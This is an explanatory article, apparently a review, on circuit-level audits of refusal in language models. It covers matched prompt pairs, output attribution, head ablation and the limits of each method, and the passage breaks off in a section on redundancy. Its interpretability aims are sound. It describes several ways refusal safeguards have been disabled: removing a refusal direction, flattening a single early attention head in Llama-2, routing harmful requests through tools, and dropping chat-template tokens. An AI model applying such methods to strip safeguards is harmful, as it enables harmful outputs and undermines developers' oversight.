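# Circuit-level audits of refusal in large language models: how they scale and how far they can be trusted

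## What a circuit-level audit of refusal measures

In a circuit-level audit of refusal, an auditor tries to find which internal parts of a large language model make it decline a request. Refusal here means not doing what the prompt asks; the model usually writes a short apology instead. Developers train models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, and some models from Chinese companies also refuse questions on politically sensitive subjects. An auditor with access to the model's internals can run a prompt, record the numbers each part produces, change some of them and see whether the refusal weakens. The auditor hopes to find a *circuit*, a set of parts, with the dependencies among them, that together produce the refusal.

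### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds for each token position a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. Every layer of the model adds to this vector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give the update at layer *l* and position *t* in a form equivalent to

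h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attn(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

where h is the residual stream, Attn the output of the layer's attention heads and MLP the output of its feed-forward block. An attention head carries information to a token position from the positions before it. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, has 1,152 attention heads, and a label such as L17.H17 means head 17 in layer 17. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token it could write next.

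Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an auditor can treat the final stream as a sum and work out what each head or block contributed. Later layers also take earlier layers' outputs as input, so a head that adds almost nothing directly to the final score can still matter a good deal through its effect on later heads.

Audits work with directions as well as parts. Researchers compute a vector called the *refusal direction* by averaging the residual stream over many harmful prompts and subtracting its average over many harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing this direction from a chat model's activations disables refusal and that adding it induces refusal of harmless instructions. Speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language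 Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

### One pair of prompts

When a model processes a question about Tiananmen Square, much of its internal activity relates to English grammar, dates and the form of the question. To subtract that activity, auditors use a *matched pair*, which consists of a sensitive prompt and a control prompt of the same form on an uncontroversial or harmless subject. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) pairs "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" Its political set has 120 pairs, eight in each of 15 categories. The controls keep the question's structure and geopolitical weight but leave out China. For example, the control for a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator is the same question about Vladimir Putin. A separate set of 120 pairs matches harmful requests with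 benign ones of similar form. Frank acknowledges that the match is imperfect. Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall differ in more than their sensitivity in Beijing, and the measurements also pick up those other differences.

The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over such pairs, in which the two questions differ only in the place name. By layers 15 and 16, the residual streams have separated along a direction that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls. At layer 17, the head L17.H17 attends mainly to the politically relevant token on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on controls. Frank calls it a *gate head*, meaning that later heads depend on it. Several heads at layers 22 and 23, which he calls *amplifier heads*, then strengthen the signal for refusal, although they attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. Refusal words begin to appear at layer 24 when the residual stream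 is decoded as if it were the model's final output. All eight Tiananmen prompts in the set ended in refusal.

To say that a part contributed to this outcome, an auditor needs a quantity to score, the *endpoint*. It can be generated refusal, which a human or a program judges from the text the model writes, or the size of the residual stream's projection on some direction. For his interventions on single heads Frank mostly used a token likelihood. He let the model write a short continuation of the Berlin Wall prompt, placed the same words after the Tiananmen prompt, and measured how improbable the model rated them there. Write ℓ(p) for the average of −log P(token) over the words of that continuation when they follow prompt p. The *baseline gap* of the pair, before anyone intervenes, is then

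G = ℓ(sensitive prompt) − ℓ(control prompt)

If intervening on a component in the Tiananmen run makes the Berlin continuation more likely, the gap shrinks. The component's score is the size of that reduction.

This gap reflects more than refusal. A model that answered the Tiananmen question fully and truthfully would still rate a sentence about the Berlin Wall as an unlikely reply. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, the eight on Tiananmen and one on the Falun Gong movement. It gave mostly factual, slanted or evasive answers to the rest, but every pair's gap counts toward the average. A head that narrows the average gap may therefore carry the question's subject, or a slant, and have little to do with refusal. Harmful requests are better suited to measuring it. Human raters scored 33 replies to such requests from an unaltered Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and judged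 all 33 to be refusals.

### Detection, routing and output

An audit may be used to find where the model's activations start to distinguish sensitive content from other content (*detection*), which components use this distinction to select a response (*routing*), or which components write the refusal itself (*output*). A probe that measures one of these, or an intervention that changes it, may not measure or change the others.

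The argument for keeping them apart comes largely from a companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026). Frank trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the residual stream as input, to tell politically sensitive prompts from controls. Accuracy on the training prompts was worthless as evidence, because with vectors of 4,096 numbers and only 48 political and control prompts, a probe could fit the labels perfectly even after he shuffled them at random. Another probe, trained on 16 prompts, also separated food from technology perfectly. So he trained each probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was then about 50% with shuffled labels; the table below gives it for the true labels. The other columns show how human reviewers labelled 32 Chinese-language answers from each model; an answer could carry more than one label.

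| Model (developer) | Probe accuracy, held-out topic | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B and GLM-4-9B are within a point of each other on detection but at opposite ends of the range on accuracy, so a difference in detection seems very unlikely to explain that gap. The probe figures are somewhat inflated, however, because Frank chose each model's best layer after seeing the results, and each held-out topic had only two to eight prompts. GLM-4-9B's probe score drops to 78.8% when averaged over a band of middle and late layers he had fixed beforehand. The probes also ran on different prompts from the Chinese-language questions,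 so the comparison is between models' general ability to separate such topics and their answers to particular questions about them.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Frank therefore removed the political direction from the activations of four models and reports that refusals disappeared, while removing unrelated directions, such as one for sentiment, had small and inconsistent effects. Three of the models then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. Accuracy improved only slightly, with human coders marking 15 of 32 answers as accurate before the removal and 17 of 32 after it.

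Qwen3-8B instead began to make up history, naming the wrong event in 39% of its 96 answers, with Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction seems to encode knowledge of the subject as well as its sensitivity. This complicates the later circuit study, which examines Qwen3-8B most closely, because changing the model's "detection" signal may also disrupt what it can recall.

Frank regards Yi-1.5-9B, a model from 01.AI, as a clean case of detection without routing. Probes separated its political prompts well, yet it refused none of them in English and 6.2% in Chinese. He had excluded the model from his primary results because of data quality, so the case deserves less weight than he gives it. He describes the three stages as a framework inferred from behaviour and interventions, and accepts that a different internal organisation could produce the same observations. The companion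 study did not identify the components that do the routing.

The evidence that judgement and refusal are separate is stronger for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that a chat template adds to show that the user has finished. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The refused harmless prompts showed the reverse pattern. The activations were thus organised by harmfulness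 at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one. Leaving out the closing template tokens lowered refusal of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Adding either direction to a harmless prompt could make the model refuse, so refusals alone could not show that the directions have different effects. To distinguish them, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal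 direction generally left it at "No". This result is causal evidence that the directions differ, which clusters of activations cannot provide. It also suggests that the refusal direction represents something fairly superficial, close to a tendency to begin with a negative word.

In Qwen2 and Llama 2, adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction did. Some components must therefore convert the harmfulness signal into the refusal signal. Frank starts from this inference and asks which components they are.

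Later work mostly supports the division and roughly locates it within the model's layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts that peaks at layer 9, while the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal grows from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The two are nearly at right angles throughout. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, an openly available reasoning model. However, refusal followed harmfulness specifically in only two of the paper's four models. It followed broader moral content in a third, and the fourth was indeterminate, so an auditor cannot assume that the same signal enters the routing stage in every model.

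### What counting refusals leaves out

Measuring a refusal rate does not require examining the model's internals, and for many purposes the rate is enough, but it depends on what counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The agent evaluation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a second language model as judge and instructs it to count a reply that redirects the user towards legal alternatives as a refusal. Frank reports that on one set of 120 political answers from Qwen3-8B, a deliberately conservative automated check found 9 refusals, while two human raters working independently marked 22 and 44. An internal measurement does not settle such disagreements, because someone still has to decide which replies it should explain.

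The stronger reason for looking inside a model is that the same refusal rate can have several causes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that the right repair depends on the cause, even when the refusal rate is equally low. If a model stops refusing because its representation of harm has degraded, it needs more or better safety data. If the representation is intact but the model fails to use it, the repair should target how the model reads that representation downstream. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse less when a harmful request reaches them through a software tool than when it comes up in conversation. Harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable in the activations, though generally less sharply, which suggests that the problem lies in routing or output.

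A falling refusal rate can also hide a shift from refusing questions to giving slanted answers. Across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, Frank recorded refusal rates of 6.2%, 25% and 0% on Chinese-language political questions. An automated judge scored the slant of the remaining answers at 4.33, 4.83 and 5.00 on a scale with a maximum of 5. The exact scores deserve little trust, because the sample was only 16 prompts per model and, in a related task, a human agreed with the same judge on only 14 of the 43 answers it marked as politically evasive. Even so, someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended, when the answers had apparently become more slanted. Reading the answers would have been enough to catch this. An internal audit could also show whether the newer models still detect the same content but process it differently, or no longer detect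 it in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that internal readings carry information that the reply lacks. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness measure into a classifier and applied it to harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. It labelled between 78.5% and 100% of them as harmless, depending on the model. It was less reliable on harmful prompts that the models had wrongly accepted, identifying 93.9% in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. These readings concern only what a model detects. To explain why it refused, an auditor has to find the components that act on what it detects, usually by disabling heads one at a time (*ablation*) or by replacing a head's activation on one prompt with its activation on the matched prompt (*interchange*).

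It is disputed whether those two methods still work on large models. In the spring 2026 conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes*, Frank claimed that the effect of ablating single heads weakens by a factor of up to 58 at 72 billion parameters, and that at scale "interchange is the only reliable audit". In his October 2026 revision, he claims only that interchange remained informative, among the methods he tested and under one fixed procedure, as the effects of intervening on single heads weakened.

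## Reading each component's contribution to the output

The lowest-compute way to look for the components behind a refusal is to calculate how much each one contributed to it. This is *output attribution*, usually called direct logit attribution in the literature. The auditor runs the prompt once without changing the model, records the output of every attention head and MLP block, and calculates each contribution from those outputs.

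### The calculation

If x_c(p) is what component c wrote at the final token position on prompt p, the residual stream there after the last layer is

h(p) = Σ x_c(p)

where the token's initial embedding counts as one more component. The model multiplies this stream by a separate vector for each possible next token and so obtains that token's score, its *logit*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard form of the method, which measures each component's contribution to one logit or to the difference between two.

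Frank averages the vectors of words that often open a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and subtracts the vector of an answer token, the first meaningful token the model writes in reply to the control prompt. This gives a *refusal-minus-answer direction*, u. A component that writes along u makes the refusal words more likely relative to the answer. Frank derives u from the model's vocabulary, whereas Arditi and colleagues derive their refusal direction from average activations.

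One step complicates the sum. Before computing the logits, the model normalises the stream: it divides by the stream's overall size σ(p), the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, g. Since σ depends on all the components together, the normalised stream does not split neatly into parts. Auditors get round this by computing σ once, from the full stream, and using that value for every component. With σ fixed, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain, each contribution to the logits is linear. The attribution of component c is then

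A_c(p) = u · (g ⊙ x_c(p)) / σ(p)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. These attributions add up to the model's refusal-minus-answer score on that prompt. To remove what a sensitive prompt shares with its control, the auditor subtracts one from the other:

D_c = A_c(sensitive) − A_c(control)

Frank averages D_c over all pairs and ranks the heads by its absolute size.

This worked example uses an invented model with three heads and one MLP block, in which σ is 4 on the sensitive prompt and 5 on the control. "Written" is each component's output, weighted by g and then projected onto u.

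| Component | Sensitive: written | Divided by 4 | Control: written | Divided by 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Head B | 6.0 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Head C | −2.0 | −0.50 | −2.0 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| MLP block | 3.0 | 0.75 | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0.87 |
| Total | 7.2 | 1.80 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 2.00 |

The model leans towards refusing the sensitive prompt (1.80) and slightly towards answering the control (−0.20). Head B accounts for 60% of the difference, the MLP block for 43.5% and head A for 1.5%. Head C wrote exactly the same output on both prompts but still accounts for −5%, because the prompts have different values of σ.

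Errors of this last kind occur in practice. When Frank zeroed the layer-13 gate head of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the attributions of two heads in layers 8 and 12 also changed, by about 0.0004 and 0.001. The intervention could not have affected those earlier heads, so he puts the changes down to normalisation and does not count them. Three later heads changed by between 0.003 and 0.010, so the artefact is small by comparison but not negligible.

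Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, renormalised it and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation. However, they scored single tokens, and an error that moves two logits equally would cancel in a refusal-minus-answer score. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that the rescaling is nearly the same for every head at a given step, which would distort the sizes of the attributions more than their order.

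A component's percentage share of the refusal signal means little unless the denominator is stated, because contributions can be positive or negative and, in real models, they cancel on a large scale. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split eighteen models into parts much smaller than heads and found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net total. A single prediction seemed to depend on thousands of parts or more when contributions were measured against the sum of their absolute values, but only on dozens when they were measured against the net.

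### What the attributions show in Qwen3-8B

Frank applied the method to all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B at the last token of the prompt. On 24 pairs, the layer-by-layer attributions at that token were almost the same as at the first generated token, so reading them before generation begins seems to lose little.

The highest-ranked heads were mostly in layers 28 to 35, and L35.H25, in the last layer, came first. L17.H17, which later tests identified as the gate, ranked 149th on the 24 pairs that Frank used for discovery and 292nd on the full set of 120. Its own contribution on sensitive political prompts was −0.041, slightly toward answering, so this ranking alone would not have identified it as the source of refusal. Not all gate heads have low attributions, though. In Phi-4-mini, the gate L13.H7 contributed +0.74 on harmful requests, about half as much as the strongest amplifier.

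The top of the ranking was also unstable. Frank drew 2,000 random resamples of the 24 discovery pairs and compared the top ten heads in each with the original top ten. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.66. That corresponds to about eight shared heads, so about two of the ten places depended on which prompts were sampled.

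Frank also tested whether the ranking depends on how the auditor defines the score, which resampling does not test. He compared four closely related definitions on the 120 pairs. Those that took the answer token from the model's own response to each prompt gave the same top five heads. When he used the word "The" as the answer for every pair, the ranking of all heads still correlated with the other rankings at 0.98 or above, but the Jaccard index for the top five fell to 0.25, meaning that only two of the five heads stayed. An auditor who will follow up only the top few heads therefore can't take much reassurance from the high overall correlation. L17.H17 ranked between 277th and 314th under all four definitions, so a different answer token would not have revealed it.

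These rankings still carry some information about causes. Frank's causal tests had singled out a circuit with seven heads, and five or six of those heads ranked in the top quarter under each definition. An auditor could reasonably use attribution to narrow the search to a few hundred heads, but not to choose ten.

Attention heads also account for only part of the total. MLP blocks supplied about 23% of the attribution on the varied set of 120 pairs and about 61% on prompts concentrated on a single topic, so an audit confined to heads can leave out more than half of the contribution to refusal on a given topic. The difference suggests that MLP blocks make topic-specific contributions that average out over many topics, but Frank did not identify the features responsible. When he swapped the activations of whole MLP layers between matched prompts, the strongest layer moved an internal measure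 more than the gate did. A whole layer is a much larger unit than one head, so this result does not show that the MLP blocks are the real gate.

Attribution at the last prompt token covers only the first word of the reply, and a word like "I" can begin either a helpful answer or an apology. Even by the highest human count, Qwen3-8B refused only 44 of the 120 political prompts, so on most pairs the score reflects a tendency towards words typical of refusal in a model that did not refuse.

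### Why an early head can matter and write little

Attribution counts only what a component writes directly into the final sum. Suppose an early head contributes 0.03 directly, like head A in the table, and four later heads read its output and each write 0.25 more towards refusal because of it. Removing the early head would lower the refusal score by 1.03, but its attribution is only 0.03. The other 1.00 is attributed to the four later heads.

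Something similar happens in Qwen3-8B. When Frank set the output of L17.H17 to zero, the attributions of five selected heads in layers 22 and 23 fell and that of a sixth rose. The largest change, in L22.H7, was a drop of 0.028. All the changes are small in absolute terms, but a ranking by direct contribution cannot show that any of them are effects of L17.H17.

An earlier version of Frank's paper also treated L17.H17's falling rank as a sign that later heads amplify its signal. When heads are ranked by their projection onto a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls, L17.H17 comes second among heads up to its own layer, then drops as later layers are added. Frank withdrew that interpretation in the October revision, because the head's own value never changes and its rank falls only because more heads join the list. The evidence that later heads depend on L17.H17 comes from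 the intervention.

In the causal inference terms that McGrath and colleagues use, output attribution estimates a component's *direct effect*, while removing the component measures its *total effect*, which also includes its effects through later layers. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. The direct effect was often larger, partly because later layers made up for what the researchers had removed.

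Gema and colleagues list the indirect routes that attribution misses. A later head may amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, or the earlier head's output may affect the final output only after a later MLP block converts it. A linear correction fitted to each layer can recover some of the effects that pass through later heads. In Gemma-3-27B, another Google model, such a correction raised the ranking of two heads in layer 11 that the plain method had ranked too low. The correction cannot recover effects that pass through an MLP block, because MLP blocks are not linear.

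Attribution can also overstate a head's importance. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this in a four-layer model, where an early head has a sizeable attribution even though later components erase most of its output.

Gema and colleagues made the most direct comparison with causal testing, though they studied retrieval rather than refusal. They looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer shares no words with the relevant passage. They ranked heads by direct contribution, and separately by the effect of copying each head's activation from a run with the fact into a run without it. The two rankings shared two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Even so, disabling the 50 heads with the highest contribution scores in Qwen3-8B reduced the retrieval score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 random heads hardly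 changed it. The scores were therefore useful for finding a set of heads that mattered together, but not for showing which heads mattered individually. Both methods placed most of their leading heads in the upper layers, so a concentration near the output need not be an artefact of attribution. It is unknown whether the same holds for refusal, and the position of L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B is a reason for doubt.

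### How the screen decides what gets tested

Attribution remains attractive because it covers every head with very little compute. For 120 pairs, it takes 240 runs of the model, one per prompt. Frank estimates that interchange takes about four runs per pair for each head, which would come to about 550,000 runs for all the heads of Qwen3-8B and 4,800 for ten. Most auditors will therefore pick candidate heads with a faster method and test only those, so they may never test a head that the faster method ranks too low.

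In Qwen3-8B, Frank first computed attribution for all heads, then altered heads' outputs along a single direction, and tested the ten heads with the largest effects by interchange. The intermediate step kept L17.H17 in the analysis. A cut-off at the top 100 heads by attribution would have excluded it, and on the 120-pair ranking it fell four places short of even the top quarter (288 heads).

In Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, the choice of screen changed which head Frank found. Using output attribution, he found L77.H47, close to the output. With a second screen, which looked for heads whose attribution changed when the same prompts were written in a simple code, he found L26.H40, about a third of the way through the model. He then tested both by interchange. Replacing the activation of L77.H47 with its activation on the control prompt closed 1.3% of the baseline gap, while doing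 the same with L26.H40, which output attribution had passed over, closed 2.0%. Frank's earlier version called L26.H40 a stronger gate candidate. The revision is more careful, because inserting the head's sensitive-prompt activation into the control run had a slightly negative effect, whereas a gate should push the model towards refusal. Neither screen clearly found this model's gate, and a third might have produced a different head.

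The choice of prompts also affects which head is selected. In a smaller Llama model, it was L13.H18 with 16 prompt pairs but L27.H1 with 120, which Frank gives as a reason for using at least 120 pairs in his main tests.

This dependence affects any comparison between small and large models. Frank used attribution to choose candidate heads in the nine of his twelve models that he studied less closely, including the largest. In each of his four pairs of related models, the selected head is relatively deeper in the larger model. Larger models may route refusal later, but the pattern could also come partly from using attribution to select heads, since attribution favours heads near the output and, as the Llama case shows, can miss an earlier head with a larger effect. Frank does not claim to know the cause.

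An auditor can reduce the problem with moderate effort by combining candidates from several screens, as Gema and colleagues recommend for retrieval heads, and by testing a random sample of low-ranked heads to estimate how often the screens miss something. Statistical correction cannot replace these steps. Frank's significance test for L17.H17 accounts for the ten heads he tested, but it provides no information about the 1,142 he did not test by interchange.

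## Removing one attention head at a time

Attribution can suggest which heads to test. To learn whether a refusal depends on one of them, an auditor has to disable the head, rerun the prompt and compare the outcomes. Researchers use the word *ablation* for several ways of disabling a head, which leave it in quite different states. The choice of method seems to explain part of the disagreement between published results.

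### Ways to disable a head

An attention head assigns a weight to each token position up to the current one and takes the weighted average, z, of vectors from those positions (the *value vectors*). It then multiplies z by an output matrix, W, and adds Wz to the residual stream. *Zero ablation* sets z to zero, so the head adds nothing. *Mean ablation* replaces z with its average over a reference set of prompts, so the head adds its average output for those prompts and nothing specific to the prompt being tested.

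The effect of mean ablation depends a good deal on the reference set, the prompts over which the auditor averages the head's output. Suppose a head writes, on average, 3 units towards refusal on harmful prompts and 1 unit on harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, zero ablation then removes an average of 3 units. Mean ablation removes an average of 2 if the reference set is all harmless, 1 if it is half harmless and half harmful, and 0 if it is all harmful.

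A *directional intervention* changes z along one direction and leaves the rest alone. Frank starts from a detection direction v in the residual stream, which separates sensitive prompts from controls. For each head he solves for the vector whose output through W comes closest to v, scales it to unit length and calls it q. At every token position he then replaces z with

z′ = z − α (z · q) q

With α = 1, this is an ordinary projection, which removes the head's signal along q. Frank used α = 5, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For example, a signal z · q of 0.3 becomes 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2. The rest of the head's output is unchanged.

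| Operation | What replaces z | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the model still refuse if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The average of z over reference prompts | Does it still refuse if the head writes nothing specific to this prompt? |
| Directional intervention | z with its component along q rescaled | How far does the outcome depend on the head's signal in this one direction? |
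| Flattened attention | The unweighted average of the value vectors | Does it still refuse if the head cannot favour some tokens over others? |

In the earlier version of his paper, Frank called his operation "per-head ablation" and described it as projecting the direction out. In the revised version he calls it a directional intervention because, with α = 5, it is not an exact orthogonal projection. The correction affects the main dispute because his claim that single-head ablation weakens in larger models rests on this operation, not on removing heads. An auditor can't recover the effect of removing a head by dividing the result by five, since the model's response is not linear. The operation also gives a score of zero to any head that writes nothing along v, even if that head contributes in other ways.

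In Qwen3-8B, the head with the largest directional effect was L22.H7, one of the amplifiers. Intervening on it raised the probability of the control prompt's continuation by about 15% per token (0.137 in log-probability). The gate, L17.H17, ranked only sixth on the 24 discovery pairs. This ranking was more stable under resampling than the one from attribution, with an average Jaccard index of 0.92 for the top ten heads, compared with 0.66. But it consistently put an amplifier first, so its stability did not help identify the gate.

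Intervening on an attention head can make a continuation much more likely without stopping the model from refusing. In Phi-4-mini, the directional intervention on L13.H7 made each token of the control continuation about four times as probable, but when Frank intervened on that head alone, human raters still judged 32 of 33 replies to be refusals.

### One head in Llama 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, report a much stronger effect. They worked with Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads, and with Vicuna-7b, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base model. Their Safety Head Important Score, or *Ships*, measures how much disabling a head changes the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful prompt:

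Ships(q, h) = D_KL( p(q) ‖ p(q without h) )

Here q is the prompt, p is the probability distribution over the next token, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The researchers computed the score for every head, disabled the highest-scoring one and let the model write 128 tokens. Averaged over three prompt sets, the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 4% to 64% for Llama and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna.

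Zhou and colleagues estimate that their score takes 6 hours to compute for every head on one processor, whereas generating full replies with each head disabled would take about 850. However, the divergence grows with any change in the probabilities, including a change towards nonsense. They argue that because a model words its refusals so uniformly, a departure from that wording probably means it is moving towards answering. Testing that assumption requires generating the replies.

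The highest-scoring head can differ from prompt to prompt, so the rise to 64% does not show that any one head matters for refusal in general. To test for that, the researchers used a version of Ships that covers a whole set of prompts. They collected the top-layer activations for all the harmful prompts, found the main directions along which these varied, and measured how far those directions rotated when they disabled a head. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of harmful prompts answered after they disabled a single head. Each cell gives the figure for MaliciousInstruct first, then JailbreakBench.

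| Model | How they chose the head | Flattened attention | Output scaled to near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | One for the whole set | +63 / +58 | +1 / −1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Separately for each prompt | +66 / +62 | +7 / +3 |
| Vicuna-7b | One for the whole set | +13 / +24 | +11 / +16 |
| Vicuna-7b | Separately for each prompt | +17 / +30 | +15 / +9 |

A single fixed head does have a large effect in Llama. The most important was L2.H26, near the start of the model. Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention of each of the 1,024 heads in turn, and for most heads this made almost no difference. That is good evidence that the effect depends on which head is disturbed.

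The table also shows that the effect in Llama depends almost entirely on which operation is applied to the head. The researchers flattened a head's attention by multiplying its query or key matrix, which together determine the attention weights, by a number close to zero. Every position so far then gets the same weight, so the head outputs an indiscriminate average of them at roughly its usual strength. Multiplying the value matrix by the same number removes nearly all of the head's output, much like zero ablation, and this barely affected refusal.

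Zhou and colleagues infer that the head picks out safety-relevant information from the prompt. Another possibility is that refusal does not need the head's normal output, and that the indiscriminate average actively disrupts later layers. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, because the researchers applied each operation to the heads that ranked highest under it, and in Llama the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped. If refusal survived zeroing L2.H26 itself, the disruption explanation would be much more plausible.

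The position of L2.H26 suggests that it belongs to detection, not routing. In the models that Frank examined, signals for sensitive content form only well after layer 2. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, the chat model stayed about as safe as before, so safety training probably did not create the head's role. Disturbing an early head that helps a model recognise what a request is about could break refusal even if the head plays no part in choosing the response.

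The exact percentages are also open to doubt. The researchers counted a reply as a harmful answer if it contained no phrase from a set list. The list includes "However" and "In fact", so they will have counted some harmful answers as refusals. They also counted vague replies as harmful if no listed phrase appeared. They screened out very short and repetitive text, and scores on five standard reasoning and comprehension tests fell only slightly, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results.

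The prompt format may matter more. The researchers gave the prompts either bare or under plain "Query" and "Answer" headings, without Llama's own chat format or a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refuses much less when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal may be easier to break in this setting than in ordinary use. The method also does not always point to one place. *Sahara*, which extends it to groups of heads, marked heads in both early and late layers when *ASGuard* (2025) re-ran it.

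### No necessary head in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested each of the 336 attention heads (28 layers with 12 heads each) in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, by zeroing them one at a time throughout generation. The refusal rate did not fall for any of them.

A bug could produce the same result. Auditors usually intervene through a *hook*, code that overwrites a chosen component's values when the computation reaches it. If the hook never runs, every head looks unnecessary. Kwon first disabled all the attention heads in one layer, expecting such a large intervention to have some effect. Refusal stayed at 100%, which could mean either that the hook never ran or that the model was robust to the intervention. Kwon then compared the next-token logits with and without the intervention. Zeroing one head moved the logit vector by a distance of about 23,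 and zeroing all the attention in layer 12 moved it by about 123. This showed that the hook was working and that the model kept refusing despite a real change to its computation.

Removing more attention layers, starting from the first, reduced the model's replies to strings of unrelated words. With all attention removed, the model wrote the same string for every prompt. The program that scored refusals looked for stock phrases and counted replies without them as non-refusals. The experiment therefore appeared to give the opposite result, with refusal falling to zero as soon as the first layer's attention was removed.

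A model that can no longer write a sentence can't comply with any request, harmful or harmless, so an audit should not count it as having stopped refusing. If auditors counted nonsense as the end of refusal, every component the model needs to produce language would look like part of the refusal circuit. Kwon therefore requires that the model move from refusing harmful requests to answering them coherently, without comparable damage to its replies to harmless ones. No intervention on attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B met this standard.

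Kwon checked a larger model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, less thoroughly. He disabled attention in each of the 40 layers separately, using 16 prompts that the model normally refused. Disabling it in the first layer reduced refusals from 16 to 11, the only drop of 30 percentage points or more. Kwon attributes this to the layer's general role in early processing. Refusal stayed near 100% for the other 39 layers, but 16 prompts are too few to exclude modest effects. Even when no reply changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. Kwon also kept no generated text from this model, so nobody can check for the problem that reading the replies revealed in the smaller model. He did not test individual heads in the larger model or MLP blocks in either model.

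The contrast with Llama 2 is smaller than it first appears. Kwon zeroed heads, and when Zhou and colleagues nearly zeroed single heads in Llama, the share of harmful prompts answered changed by between −1 and +7 percentage points, so the two models roughly agree on that operation. In Vicuna, however, nearly zeroing one head raised the share by 9 to 16 points. The models, prompt formats and scoring rules also differ, so the operation is probably only part of the explanation. Flattening the attention of each head in Qwen2.5-1.5B would be an obvious next test.

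### Redundancy

Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 6. Removing any one head lowers the score to 9, so the model still refuses. Removing any five lowers it to 5, so the model answers. An auditor who removes the heads one at a time and counts refusals will see no effect from any of them, even though the refusal comes entirely from these ten heads.

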